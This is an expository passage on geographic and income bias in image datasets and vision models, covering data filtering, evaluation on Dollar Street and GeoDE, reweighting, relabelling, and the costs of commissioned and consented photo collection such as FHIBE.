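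Developers can easily miss such losses because they often choose filters by how well the resulting models do on ImageNet and COCO. Both datasets draw heavily on Flickr, so a filter can look like an improvement just by favouring photos like Flickr's.

Repeated filtering could make matters worse. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, warn that a model which keeps choosing its own training data may settle on a biased set of easy examples. Their method keeps all the pairs but gives double weight to the 30% or 40% that the model scores highest. The model then trains further and selects again, so it can later pick pairs that it scored low at first.

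With pass rates of 48% for English captions and 20% for the rest, an ordinary filter makes an English caption 2.4 times as likely to end up in the training data. By a rough calculation, double weighting could lower that ratio to 1.48/1.20, or about 1.2. Nicolicioiu and colleagues report that the method performs better overall than training on unfiltered data, but they designed it to cope with noisy captions and didn't measure which groups it helps.

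### When a gap does little harm

A gap in the data causes no errors if the finished model is never used on images of what is missing. A camera that sorts tomatoes in a Dutch greenhouse doesn't need training photos of Nigerian kitchens. In the weighted sum at the start of this section, the missing group's share of the images in use is zero.

A gap may also be harmless even if the model is used on the missing group, as long as the task doesn't depend on how that group differs. A program that turns sideways photos upright can probably learn from almost any country's pictures, because floors are at the bottom everywhere. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, σ is then zero and only the total number of examples matters.

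Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found real cases of this. They took pretrained models and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source.

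The best of the predictors tested for which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data was how far apart the two groups lay in the model's internal representation, the numbers into which it converts each image. Alloula and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the two groups' images have nearly the same representations within each diagnosis, and developers retrain only the model's last layer, then changing the groups' shares can't help one group much more than the other. Three common explanations didn't reliably predict which groups would benefit: that the group had been rare in the earlier training, that the model had started out worse on it, or that it had an unusual mix of healthy and sick patients.

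Even leaving people out of the data altogether sometimes does little harm early in training. *PASS* (2021) introduced a dataset without humans for pretraining, in which a model learns general visual features from unlabelled images before developers adapt it to a task. Removing people had almost no effect on performance in most later tasks, and pretraining on PASS worked about as well as pretraining on ImageNet even for estimating human poses. Developers still used images of people to train the models for that task, so the result doesn't show that a pose detector can do without them.

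A dataset builder can check in advance whether a gap is likely to matter by running photos from both the included group and the missing group through a pretrained model and comparing the representations for each label. This requires at least a few photos from the missing group. If the model represents a charcoal stove almost the same way as a flowerpot, and far from other stoves, that is a warning. A small distance between the two groups doesn't show that the gap is harmless, because the model may never have learned to tell them apart.

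## Testing trained models across countries, incomes and groups

Comparing representations can suggest a gap, but only testing the finished model shows how often it fails and on whose photos. The test photos need to come from a different source than the training data. The results should include each group's score, number of photos and margin of error, with the worst group's score shown next to the average.

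### Why a test set from the same platform hides the problem

Developers often set aside a random tenth of a dataset and test the model on it. With a Flickr dataset, that tenth has the same gaps as the rest, so failing to recognise charcoal stoves barely lowers a model's score. Scoring each country separately helps only if the platform has typical photos of that country. If most of the photos of Kenyan kitchens came from tourists in hotels, a high score for Kenya would be weak evidence that the model works in Kenyan homes.

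A random split also puts photos from the same contributors in both the training set and the test set. This would happen with nearly all of YFCC100M's most active contributors, who supplied thousands of items each. The model could then score well because it was trained on photos of the same kitchens and streets. Keeping all of a contributor's photos in one set solves that problem, but the test still covers only Flickr users.

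A model can do better on familiar tests but worse across countries. Pouget and colleagues trained some models on English-only data and others on translated captions from the whole web. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and were about 5 points better at matching COCO photos with their captions, but they did 1.4 points worse on Dollar Street, the collection of household photos from many countries.

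### Sample sizes and the worst group

If a model gets a share a of n independent photos right, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

At 80% accuracy, testing on 100 photos per group gives a margin of error of ±7.8 percentage points. Reducing it to ±3 points takes about 680 photos per group.

Photos of the same home aren't independent, though, because they share the same light, camera and furniture. With m photos per home, and a correlation r between the results for photos of one home, the variance grows by a factor of

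1 + (m − 1) × r

If r, the correlation between a model's results on photos from the same home, is only 0.05, then 5,000 photos from 50 homes give about as much information as 840 independent photos. The same number of photos from 500 homes gives about as much as 3,400. A test report should therefore give the number of homes or photographers as well as the number of photos.

The lowest score is also partly due to chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 50 countries, and a team tests it on 100 independent photos from each. On average, the worst country will score about 71% and the best about 89%, a gap of 18 points that comes entirely from chance. The team can check by testing the model on new photos from the countries that did worst, because a gap that came from chance will mostly disappear.

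### Bridegrooms in India and soap in Nepal

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google carried out one of the first tests of this kind in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). They began by estimating where the images in Open Images and ImageNet came from. They could assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million photos in Open Images, and to a smaller share of ImageNet.

| Country | Share of located Open Images photos | Share of located ImageNet photos |
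|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

China and India each had about 18% of the world's people at the time, so their representation ratios in Open Images were roughly 0.06 and 0.11. Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the photos with a known location.

The team then tested two image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. Crowd workers in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures that matched a given label and came from a community they identified with. Both classifiers gave the right label a much lower probability for the workers' pictures of bridegrooms than for the standard test pictures, and the one trained on ImageNet tended to label them "chain mail". The team also gathered web images of people from 15 countries. The classifier trained on Open Images recognised American and Australian bridegrooms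 with consistently high confidence, but its confidence varied widely for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

Shankar and colleagues published plots of these probabilities without accuracy figures, and chose examples with a noticeable difference. Other labels gave similar results in every country. The workers also found their pictures through search engines, which use image classifiers. Pictures that are hard to classify may never have appeared in the search results, so the real drop could be larger.

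*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used Dollar Street to measure accuracy directly. Dollar Street's photographers had taken pictures of families' belongings and recorded each family's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Removing abstract topics such as "most loved item" left 20,455 photos of 117 kinds of thing from 264 homes in 54 countries.

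"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" tested six systems on photos of household items. Five were services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM offered in February 2019, and the sixth was a model trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. Human annotators counted a result as correct if any of a system's top five predictions matched the label. All six systems were more accurate on photos from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photos from the United States. A system that Facebook used internally showed a similar pattern by country.

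One photo shows soap in a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, including cheese, bread, cake and spam. Another photo shows soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month. Several systems labelled it as a sink, tap or bathroom accessory, which is closer but still wrong.

### Separating income from location

A performance gap between countries may reflect differences in income, because country and income are closely linked in Dollar Street. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) counted the photos for each combination of country and income in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*.

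| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African photos come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. Suppose a model's accuracy depends only on income and is 60% for low-income homes, 75% for medium-income homes and 85% for high-income homes in every region. It would score 67% for Africa and 80% for Europe, even though location has no effect. Comparing only medium-income homes would remove most of this misleading gap, and every region has more than 1,400 photos from such homes.

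To separate the effect of income from that of location, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 photos from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income. They concluded that both income and location affect accuracy.

The Indian result is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of photos. Each income group had only about 200 photos, which gives a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points even if the photos were independent. Homes in Dollar Street supplied an average of 77 photos each. If Indian homes supplied about as many, each group came from only two or three families. The researchers also showed the link in a graph without reporting how strong it was. The full collection has since grown to include 4,704 photos from India, so a larger test is possible.

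### What the misrecognised photos had in common

Gustafson and colleagues studied which visual differences accompany these errors. For each kind of object, they picked three typical photos, usually the ones an image classifier had recognised most confidently. Ten annotators then compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photos with those examples and marked how each differed, using 16 factors such as colour, pose, texture and lighting.

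The researchers tested CLIP and several other models on the same photos. CLIP's top-5 accuracy (the share of photos for which the right label was among its five best guesses) was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. To link factors with mistakes, the team used an error ratio:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among the model's errors as among all photos, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. Across all incomes, CLIP's ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for partly hidden objects and 0.73 for objects that looked small. In low-income homes, texture had the highest ratio, 1.7, and darker lighting was also among the main factors. For photos of sofas in Africa, the ratio for texture was 7.2.

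These ratios can make texture look more important than it is. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of the low-income photos and 2.0% of the high-income ones. A ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 27.5% of CLIP's low-income errors were on photos marked for texture, so nearly three-quarters were on photos without the mark. Leaving out every photo marked for texture would cut the low-income error rate by only about a fifth. The typical photos were also ones that a classifier found easy, so a photo's difference from them partly reflects how hard it is for a classifier.

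The gap depended a lot on the object. Roofs, ceilings and floors differed most between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones looked much the same everywhere. Accuracy fell about three times as much for the quarter of object types that differed most between incomes as for the quarter that differed least.

The team also tested a model trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photos marked for texture, its top-5 accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 25.2% for the ordinary version. This small improvement suggests that texture causes some of the errors, but the model still got most of these photos wrong.

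### Better ImageNet scores and wider gaps between regions

Models improved quickly on ImageNet during these years, and Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, checked whether the improvement reached homes around the world. They ran 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a set of about 62,000 photos of 40 common objects that people in six world regions took for the project. They defined a model's geographic disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

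disparity = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|

On average, a model that did 10 points better on ImageNet did only 5.3 points better on Dollar Street, but 14.4 points better on three other tests that researchers often use to test models on unfamiliar pictures, such as sketches and objects in odd positions. Progress on those three tests was therefore a poor guide to progress on photos taken in homes.

On Dollar Street, accuracy for Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy for Africa, so the gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest ones. The gap was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model and averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older family of models. On GeoDE, the gaps were much smaller, at 6.5 and 5.0 points, and ImageNet scores didn't predict whether they would shrink or grow.

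The tripling is less alarming than it sounds, because a very weak model can't have a large gap. If accuracy rises from 10% to 40% in Europe and from 5% to 25% in Africa, the gap triples from 5 to 15 points, even though accuracy has grown fivefold in Africa and only fourfold in Europe. African users are better off than before, but they still get a much worse product than Europeans. A test report should give each region's accuracy as well as the gap, so that readers can see how both have changed.

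Some models performed almost equally well across regions. DINOv2, trained on a large curated collection, had a gap of only 2.46 points between Europe and Africa on GeoDE, the smallest in the study. It still had a significant gap on Dollar Street.

### What tests of newer models show

Accuracy gaps on GeoDE have become small, but those between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street remain large. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported both gaps, in percentage points, for models of three sizes that they had trained on up to 100 billion image-text pairs.

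| Test and model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap on Dollar Street, small model | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Income gap on Dollar Street, medium model | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Income gap on Dollar Street, large model | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Regional gap on GeoDE, small model | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Regional gap on GeoDE, medium model | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
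| Regional gap on GeoDE, large model | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Increasing the training data from one billion to 100 billion pairs slightly reduced the average disparity, by about 1.0 point on Dollar Street and 0.5 on GeoDE. But the income gap hardly changed for the large model and grew for the medium one, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that 100 billion pairs reduce the disparity is doubtful for income. With 100 billion pairs, the large model got 95.2% of GeoDE photos right but only 52.6% of Dollar Street photos.

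Even GeoDE's gap may matter to users. When overall accuracy is about 95%, a gap of 2.7 points could mean an error rate of 3.5% in one region and 6.2% in another, which is nearly twice as high. GeoDE is also an easier test, since it covers 40 common objects and doesn't sort homes by income. Still, a model with such scores recognises a chair or a bicycle well in every region, which is an improvement.

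More recent work also suggests that better models haven't removed the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) introduced a score for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. On a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street photos, models with better scores were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more percentage points for richer homes. The sample covered monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it left out the poorest families.

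Current large vision-language models can do much more than name objects, and researchers have found regional differences in some of these other tasks. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models where photos were taken. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average score of 56.3%, and scores were up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. The test had only 810 images, so part of the regional difference may be due to chance. Some places are also easier to identify because they have more readable signs or unusual buildings.

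*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on social customs in 16 countries. The models saw pairs of nearly identical images and had to decide whether each image followed a local custom, broke it or had nothing to do with it. For example, a plate with four painted fish is an offensive gift in Japan because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but a plate with three fish is fine. Gemini 3 Flash got both images right for 25.3% of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The models did worst on countries in the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya.

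Local annotators checked the labels in *NormViz*, but software had generated or edited 93% of the images. The test also measures knowledge more than image recognition. Some of GPT-5.2's errors came from misreading the images, but it still failed on more than half of the pairs when it read descriptions instead, scoring 45.3%. A low score for Kenya on this test doesn't mean that the model would fail to recognise a Kenyan stove.

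None of these studies reports accuracy by household income for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Those models are far more capable than the ones in the table above and may have closed much of the gap in naming household objects. A company that plans to use one can check by running it on Dollar Street and comparing the results for each income group. It should also test the model on new photos, because Dollar Street has been public for years and the developer may have trained the model on it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing from the training data any images that matched their test images.

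Even the best existing tests cover a limited set of objects. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) listed the 100 objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots, that appeared least often when they relabelled Dollar Street. Only five of these were among Dollar Street's original categories. None were among GeoDE's, so a model could get a perfect score on GeoDE without recognising any of them.

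### How much of the gap comes from the training data

A model may score lower on photos of poor homes for reasons other than its training data. The photos might be of lower quality, the labels might be wrong, or the rooms might be so dark and crowded that any model would make more errors.

Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.05) between image resolution and accuracy. But they measured resolution in dots per inch, which doesn't show whether a photo is blurred or dark, and their own annotators linked darkness with errors. They also found only weak correlations (below 0.25) between a model's accuracy on each kind of object and the number of ImageNet training images of that object. This rules out an overall shortage of images of certain objects, such as sofas, as the main explanation for the errors. There could still be too few images of sofas from poor homes, because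 the count doesn't separate them from other sofas.

The effect of clutter is harder to separate from other causes. A family that cooks, eats and sleeps in one room will have more objects in each photo, and some will hide others. A team could test for this effect by cropping every photo to the labelled object and running the model again. If the gap shrank, clutter would probably be part of the cause, though cropping also removes surroundings that help a model recognise the object.

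The labels are a bigger problem, because Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its purpose. Its "refrigerators" include pots that poorer families use to keep food cool. A photo labeled "toothpaste", from a Malawian home with an income of $84 a month, shows charcoal, which the family uses to clean their teeth. A model that predicts "charcoal" is marked wrong even though it identified the object correctly.

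Nwatu and colleagues estimate that the label doesn't match the object in about 38% of the photos. They had AI models name each object and GPT-4o compare the name with the label. The estimate may be too high because the naming models could make the same kinds of mistakes as the models being tested, especially in photos of poor homes. However, the team corrected 1,458 names by hand.

Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed the labels on 18.1% of the photos they annotated, and a second group, from several countries, rejected the label in about half of their judgements on those photos. People from the region where a photo was taken disagreed with the label about as often as outsiders did (49.1% and 46.8%). The researchers take this as evidence that regional ideas of what a word means don't cause the gap. But it also suggests that many labels look wrong to locals and outsiders alike, which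 would lower a model's score wherever such labels are common.

Nwatu and colleagues then replaced the labels with descriptions of what each object is for, such as "object used for sleeping" for both a bed and a straw mat. This reduced CLIP's gap between high- and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points, but a large part of it remained. The model and photos stayed the same, so poor labels must account for part of the measured gap.

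The best evidence about training data comes from training the same kind of model on different data with equal computing power. Pouget and colleagues did this with ten billion training examples per model, and trained three models on each version of the data to measure how much results varied by chance. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With images from the whole web and translated captions, the gap was 27.4 points. The test photos and labels were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the change. The language filter accounted for about a sixth of the gap. Some of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on North American and European photos, though accuracy rose overall.

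In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the images from that of the captions' language. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web and used a model to select those whose captions best matched the images. Two of their training sets each had 25.6 million pairs, with all captions in English. For one, the team selected pairs by their original captions, a method that favoured English captions, and then translated the rest into English. For the other, they translated the captions before selecting pairs, so the set included more images from non-English pages.

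Accuracy on GeoDE's worst region was 66.8% with the first set and 70.9% with the second. The first set's images gave 68.8% with their original captions, so translating the captions after selection didn't help. The gain must therefore have come from choosing different image-text pairs. In the comparison that the researchers highlight, translated data raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average over the regions and by 5.5 points for Africa. ImageNet accuracy also improved, unlike in Pouget and colleagues' experiment, so improving results for Africa needn't lower accuracy on standard tests.

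Richards and colleagues found a much larger effect when they retrained only the last layer of a model trained on ImageNet. That layer turns the model's internal representation into a label.

| Measure | Before retraining on Dollar Street | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Regional gap on Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Accuracy on GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
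| Regional gap on GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The model's internal representation didn't change, so it must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise these objects. Part of the improvement on Dollar Street probably came from learning its labelling conventions, such as counting a cooling pot as a refrigerator. If the training and test sets included photos of the same homes, that would also have helped. Neither explanation applies to GeoDE, which has different photos and more ordinary labels. The smaller gap there is better evidence that a modest number of photos from a wider range of homes can make a model's accuracy more equal.

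## Deciding whether to reweight, relabel or collect new images

New photos from a wider range of homes made accuracy more equal in Richards and colleagues' experiment, but commissioning photos is the most expensive fix. A team can first try giving scarce images more weight, correcting the labels or collecting images from more of the web. Which of these will work depends mainly on how many typical images of the missing group the dataset already has, if any.

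### Giving scarce images more weight

Reweighting costs almost nothing, because the images stay the same and only their influence changes. Each image gets the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the dataset

In reweighting, each image's weight is 1 divided by its group's representation ratio, with the target population as the baseline. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, and a group supplies 4% of them but makes up 20% of the target population. Each of the group's 400 images gets a weight of 0.20/0.04, or 5. Each of the other 9,600 gets 0.80/0.96, or about 0.83.

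A team can use the weights to correct a test score. If a model is wrong on 30% of the group's images and 10% of the others, its unweighted error rate is 10.8%, but its weighted rate is 14%, which is what users would experience. The team can also use the weights in training. In the earlier stove example, each charcoal photo would get a weight of 10 (0.50/0.05), so training would favour the model that is better at recognising charcoal stoves.

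Unequal weights make averages less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few images. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (400 × 5² + 9,600 × 0.83²) ≈ 6,000

The 10,000 weighted images estimate an overall average about as precisely as 6,000 images drawn in the right proportions. The loss grows quickly as the group gets rarer in the dataset. The table keeps the total at 10,000 and the target share at 20%.

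| Images of the group | Weight of each | Weight of the other images | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 0.83 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.81 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.80 | 246 |
| 0 | Undefined | – | – |

With only ten images of the group, one odd photo affects the result as much as 250 photos of other people. If the dataset has no images of the group, the reweighting formula divides by zero, and reweighting can't help.

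The effective size describes the precision of an average and is a poor guide to how well a large model will learn. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised seven rare languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, to 1% each of their training data. Hindi had made up 0.267% of the original data, so its weight was about 4, while Maori had made up 0.001%, so its weight was about 1,000. By the formula, the effective size fell by roughly nine-tenths, almost entirely because of Maori. Yet the models improved on the rare languages and on tests of cultural diversity, and did only slightly worse on common languages. However, the dataset had 100 billion image-text pairs, so even Maori had a million, and few teams have that many examples of a rare group.

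Reweighting can't change what the images show. To make Sierra Leone count as much as Switzerland among Flickr's geotagged images, a team would give each Sierra Leonean photo 17.7 times the weight of a Swiss one. But non-locals took most of the Sierra Leonean photos, so this would mostly give more weight to what visitors noticed. The team could give extra weight to the locals' photos, but if visitors had taken every photo of a group, no weighting would show how its members live.

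Pouget and colleagues found this problem in Crossmodal-3600, a test set with 100 Open Images photos for each of 36 languages. After looking at the photos, they concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 photos from the Arab world, 12 were of cars. Models trained only on English captions matched the photos to English captions about as well as models trained on worldwide data, but the worldwide models did clearly better on tests with more typical local images.

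### Labelling objects by what people use them for

Sometimes the dataset already contains the needed images, but their labels make them hard to find. Relabelling takes more work than reweighting because people or models have to examine every photo, but it needs no new photos.

The Culture Affordance Atlas, which Nwatu and colleagues made from Dollar Street in December 2025, groups household objects by function. The team started with seven broad activities, such as cooking and hygiene, from an anthropologist's list of things all human societies do. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence function for each of Dollar Street's 270 objective topics. Another model captioned each photo, and GPT-4 picked out which object in the caption served the function. The researchers then looked for published evidence, mostly in ethnographies, that people use each object that way. The first edition has 367 pairs of objects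 and functions, covering 288 objects and 46 functions. Twenty-one people from seven countries checked a sample of photos and accepted 90% of the function descriptions.

To measure the effect on income gaps, the team had CLIP search for each topic's photos. For a topic with 100 photos, they counted how many of CLIP's 100 best matches were right. Replacing the topic names with functions narrowed the gap by 6 points for CLIP and by 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer model. But CLIP also found fewer of the right photos overall. Because its average and its gap both fell, its results for richer homes almost certainly got worse, which accounts for part of the narrowing.

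Some descriptions retrieved the wrong photos. Given "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", CLIP returned photos of cooking utensils. Combining the name with the function worked best, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". With these prompts, CLIP's match scores hardly depended on income. It found many more of the right photos from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones. A dataset builder should therefore add functions to the existing names rather than replace them. Some products need the names anyway, such as a carbon monoxide warning app that has to distinguish a charcoal stove from an electric one, although both are for cooking.

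Relabelling also helps to establish what is missing. Nwatu and colleagues listed 100 rare objects, and 34 of them, such as charcoal stoves, clay pots and washboards, matched no category in any of seven datasets, including ImageNet, COCO and Open Images. Open Images had categories for the most objects, 61, because it has nearly 20,000 categories. A missing category doesn't prove that the images are missing, since a photo labelled "stove" may show a charcoal one. Searching the existing photos for such objects is much cheaper than buying new ones, and if the search finds nothing, relabelling won't help.

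### Taking images from more of the web

A team can also widen its source by relaxing the language and CLIP filters that remove so many non-Western images, or by collecting a larger dataset. The argument for a larger dataset is that it contains more pictures of rare things. If an object appears in one web image in ten million, a dataset of 10 billion images has about 1,000 pictures of it, and one of 100 billion has about 10,000.

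Pouget and colleagues found that models trained on worldwide data usually do somewhat worse on ImageNet, and tested ways to reduce that loss. Each model in the table trained on the same number of examples, and all captions were in English or translated into it.

| Training data | Landmarks named correctly | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide | 49.5% | 68.2% |
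| Half English, half worldwide, mixed throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |

Mixing the two datasets in equal parts kept about four-fifths of the improvement on landmarks and lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet. The landmark test has 1,542 images, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Still, training on English data first and adding worldwide data at the end was clearly a poor choice, since the equal mix did better on both tests. A company that already has a worldwide model can adapt it by briefly training it on English data, at less than a twelfth of the cost of training a new one.

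Larger models may avoid the trade-off. *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) reports that a model trained on worldwide data beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8% on ImageNet. According to the *MetaCLIP 2* slides, only the largest model showed this gain, and smaller ones still lost some ability in English. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) combined about 1.75 million image-text pairs from regional sources with the general images of Conceptual 12M to train a small model for seven languages in Southeast Asia. The regional data improved searches in the local languages, and the general data helped the model keep its broader recognition skills.

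The evidence on scale is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion distinct pairs, using the same computing power. They found no significant change on standard Western tests (p = 0.9) but a significant improvement on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). The table shows accuracy for their largest model.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs | Change (points) |
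|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% | +0.7 |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 51.4% | 52.6% | +1.2 |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 95.1% | 95.2% | +0.1 |
| Naming landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% | +1.3 |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street photo was taken | 40.9% | 46.3% | +5.4 |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE photo | 49.8% | 52.4% | +2.6 |

Most of the improvement on cultural tasks came from guessing where a photo was taken, so the model had learned more about how places differ, which may help with other tasks. But few users need a model to guess their country, and ten times as many images made it only 1.2 points better at naming household objects. The income gap on Dollar Street also hardly changed.

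A targeted search can do more to fill a particular gap, as the high share of South American images among those with Spanish captions suggests. But even the largest crawl will have few photos of ordinary kitchens from places where hardly anyone posts them.

### Paying people to take photographs

A team that can't find typical photos can commission them. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for *GeoDE* through Appen, a company that recruits online workers. More than 4,500 people photographed objects such as stoves, houses and dustbins. Workers could submit up to three photos per task, each of a different object. The instructions asked for new photos, taken in good light with the phone's location switched on. The object had to be in full view and fill at least a quarter of the picture. Appen's staff checked every submission. The dataset has 61,940 images, which cost $1.08 each, or about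 $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

To see what such photos add to training, the team took 38,353 ImageNet images of the same kinds of object and replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE photos. They retrained only the last layer of a model, once on the original set and once on the mixed one.

| Test | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
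| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoDE, average of six regions | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, 13 kinds of object | 60% | 69% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points for Africa but also by 20 points for Europe, which ImageNet already covers well. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from training on photos taken under the same instructions as the test photos. The 9-point improvement on Dollar Street is better evidence that the training photos help more widely, because other photographers took its pictures for another purpose.

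Not every object benefited. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures but fell from 89% to 85% for stoves. The instructions to workers may partly explain the drop. Workers sent in too few photos of stoves until the team defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Someone who cooks on charcoal could conclude that their stove didn't count. A team that commissions photos should first test its wording on people from the missing group, since a narrow definition can exclude the objects the team wants to collect.

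Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared how useful images from different sources were. For recognising 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street photos, 250 Dollar Street images were as useful as 3,000 from GeoDE. For recognising them in GeoDE photos, all 4,788 suitable Dollar Street images were less useful than 250 from GeoDE. The researchers take this to mean that a GeoDE image is more useful. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a photo is most useful for recognising others taken in the same way. If so, a company should ask future users for photos taken as they would when using the product, including dark and blurred ones.

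A limited budget should go to new photos of the objects that gain most from them. When the team added GeoDE photos from one region at a time, spices, waste containers and cleaning equipment were among the objects that improved most in nearly every region. Accuracy was still rising when the team had used all the available photos, so more would probably have raised it further.

### What consent and self-reported attributes cost

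Photographs of people cost far more, as Sony's AI research division found when it made the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone whose image the team kept signed a consent form, and software painted over bystanders. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photo. Median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time the task took, and participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money.

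Sony bought 28,703 images for about $308,500, an average of $10.75 each, and discarded nearly two-thirds of them. The researchers rejected 6,868 for poor quality or because they didn't meet the specifications, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected the person who submitted the photo was not the person in it. Each published image therefore cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, raising the cost per published image to about $74, not counting the time of the 25 staff members who worked on the project.

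The companies that recruited participants offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which may have encouraged others to commit fraud by submitting strangers' photos. The images that Sony removed were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them changed the balance of the dataset.

Rules on who could take part also left people out. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that participants had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. The team planned roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people.

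FHIBE's terms allow testing but forbid training, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. A company can use it to find out that its face detector fails on some people, but has to get its training images elsewhere. FHIBE's photos are also less varied than those from the web, partly because its subjects usually stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera. Its Vendi score is about 70, meaning it is as varied as a set of 70 completely different images, compared with about 86 for COCO.

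Still, detailed labels sometimes make it unnecessary to collect more images. Three face-verification models, which check whether two photos show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They suggest making the models less sensitive to hairstyle, which could be easier than collecting many more photos of women.

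### Too many combinations and too few images

A team that balances a dataset by age may still have no photos of older women with dark skin. Balancing by more attributes solves this in principle, but the number of groups grows much faster than a team's budget. FHIBE has 5 age groups, 6 pronoun categories, 20 ancestry regions and 6 skin tones, which make 3,600 possible combinations. Only 1,234 of these occur, and half of those have nine images or fewer. If a model is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from nine images has a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points.

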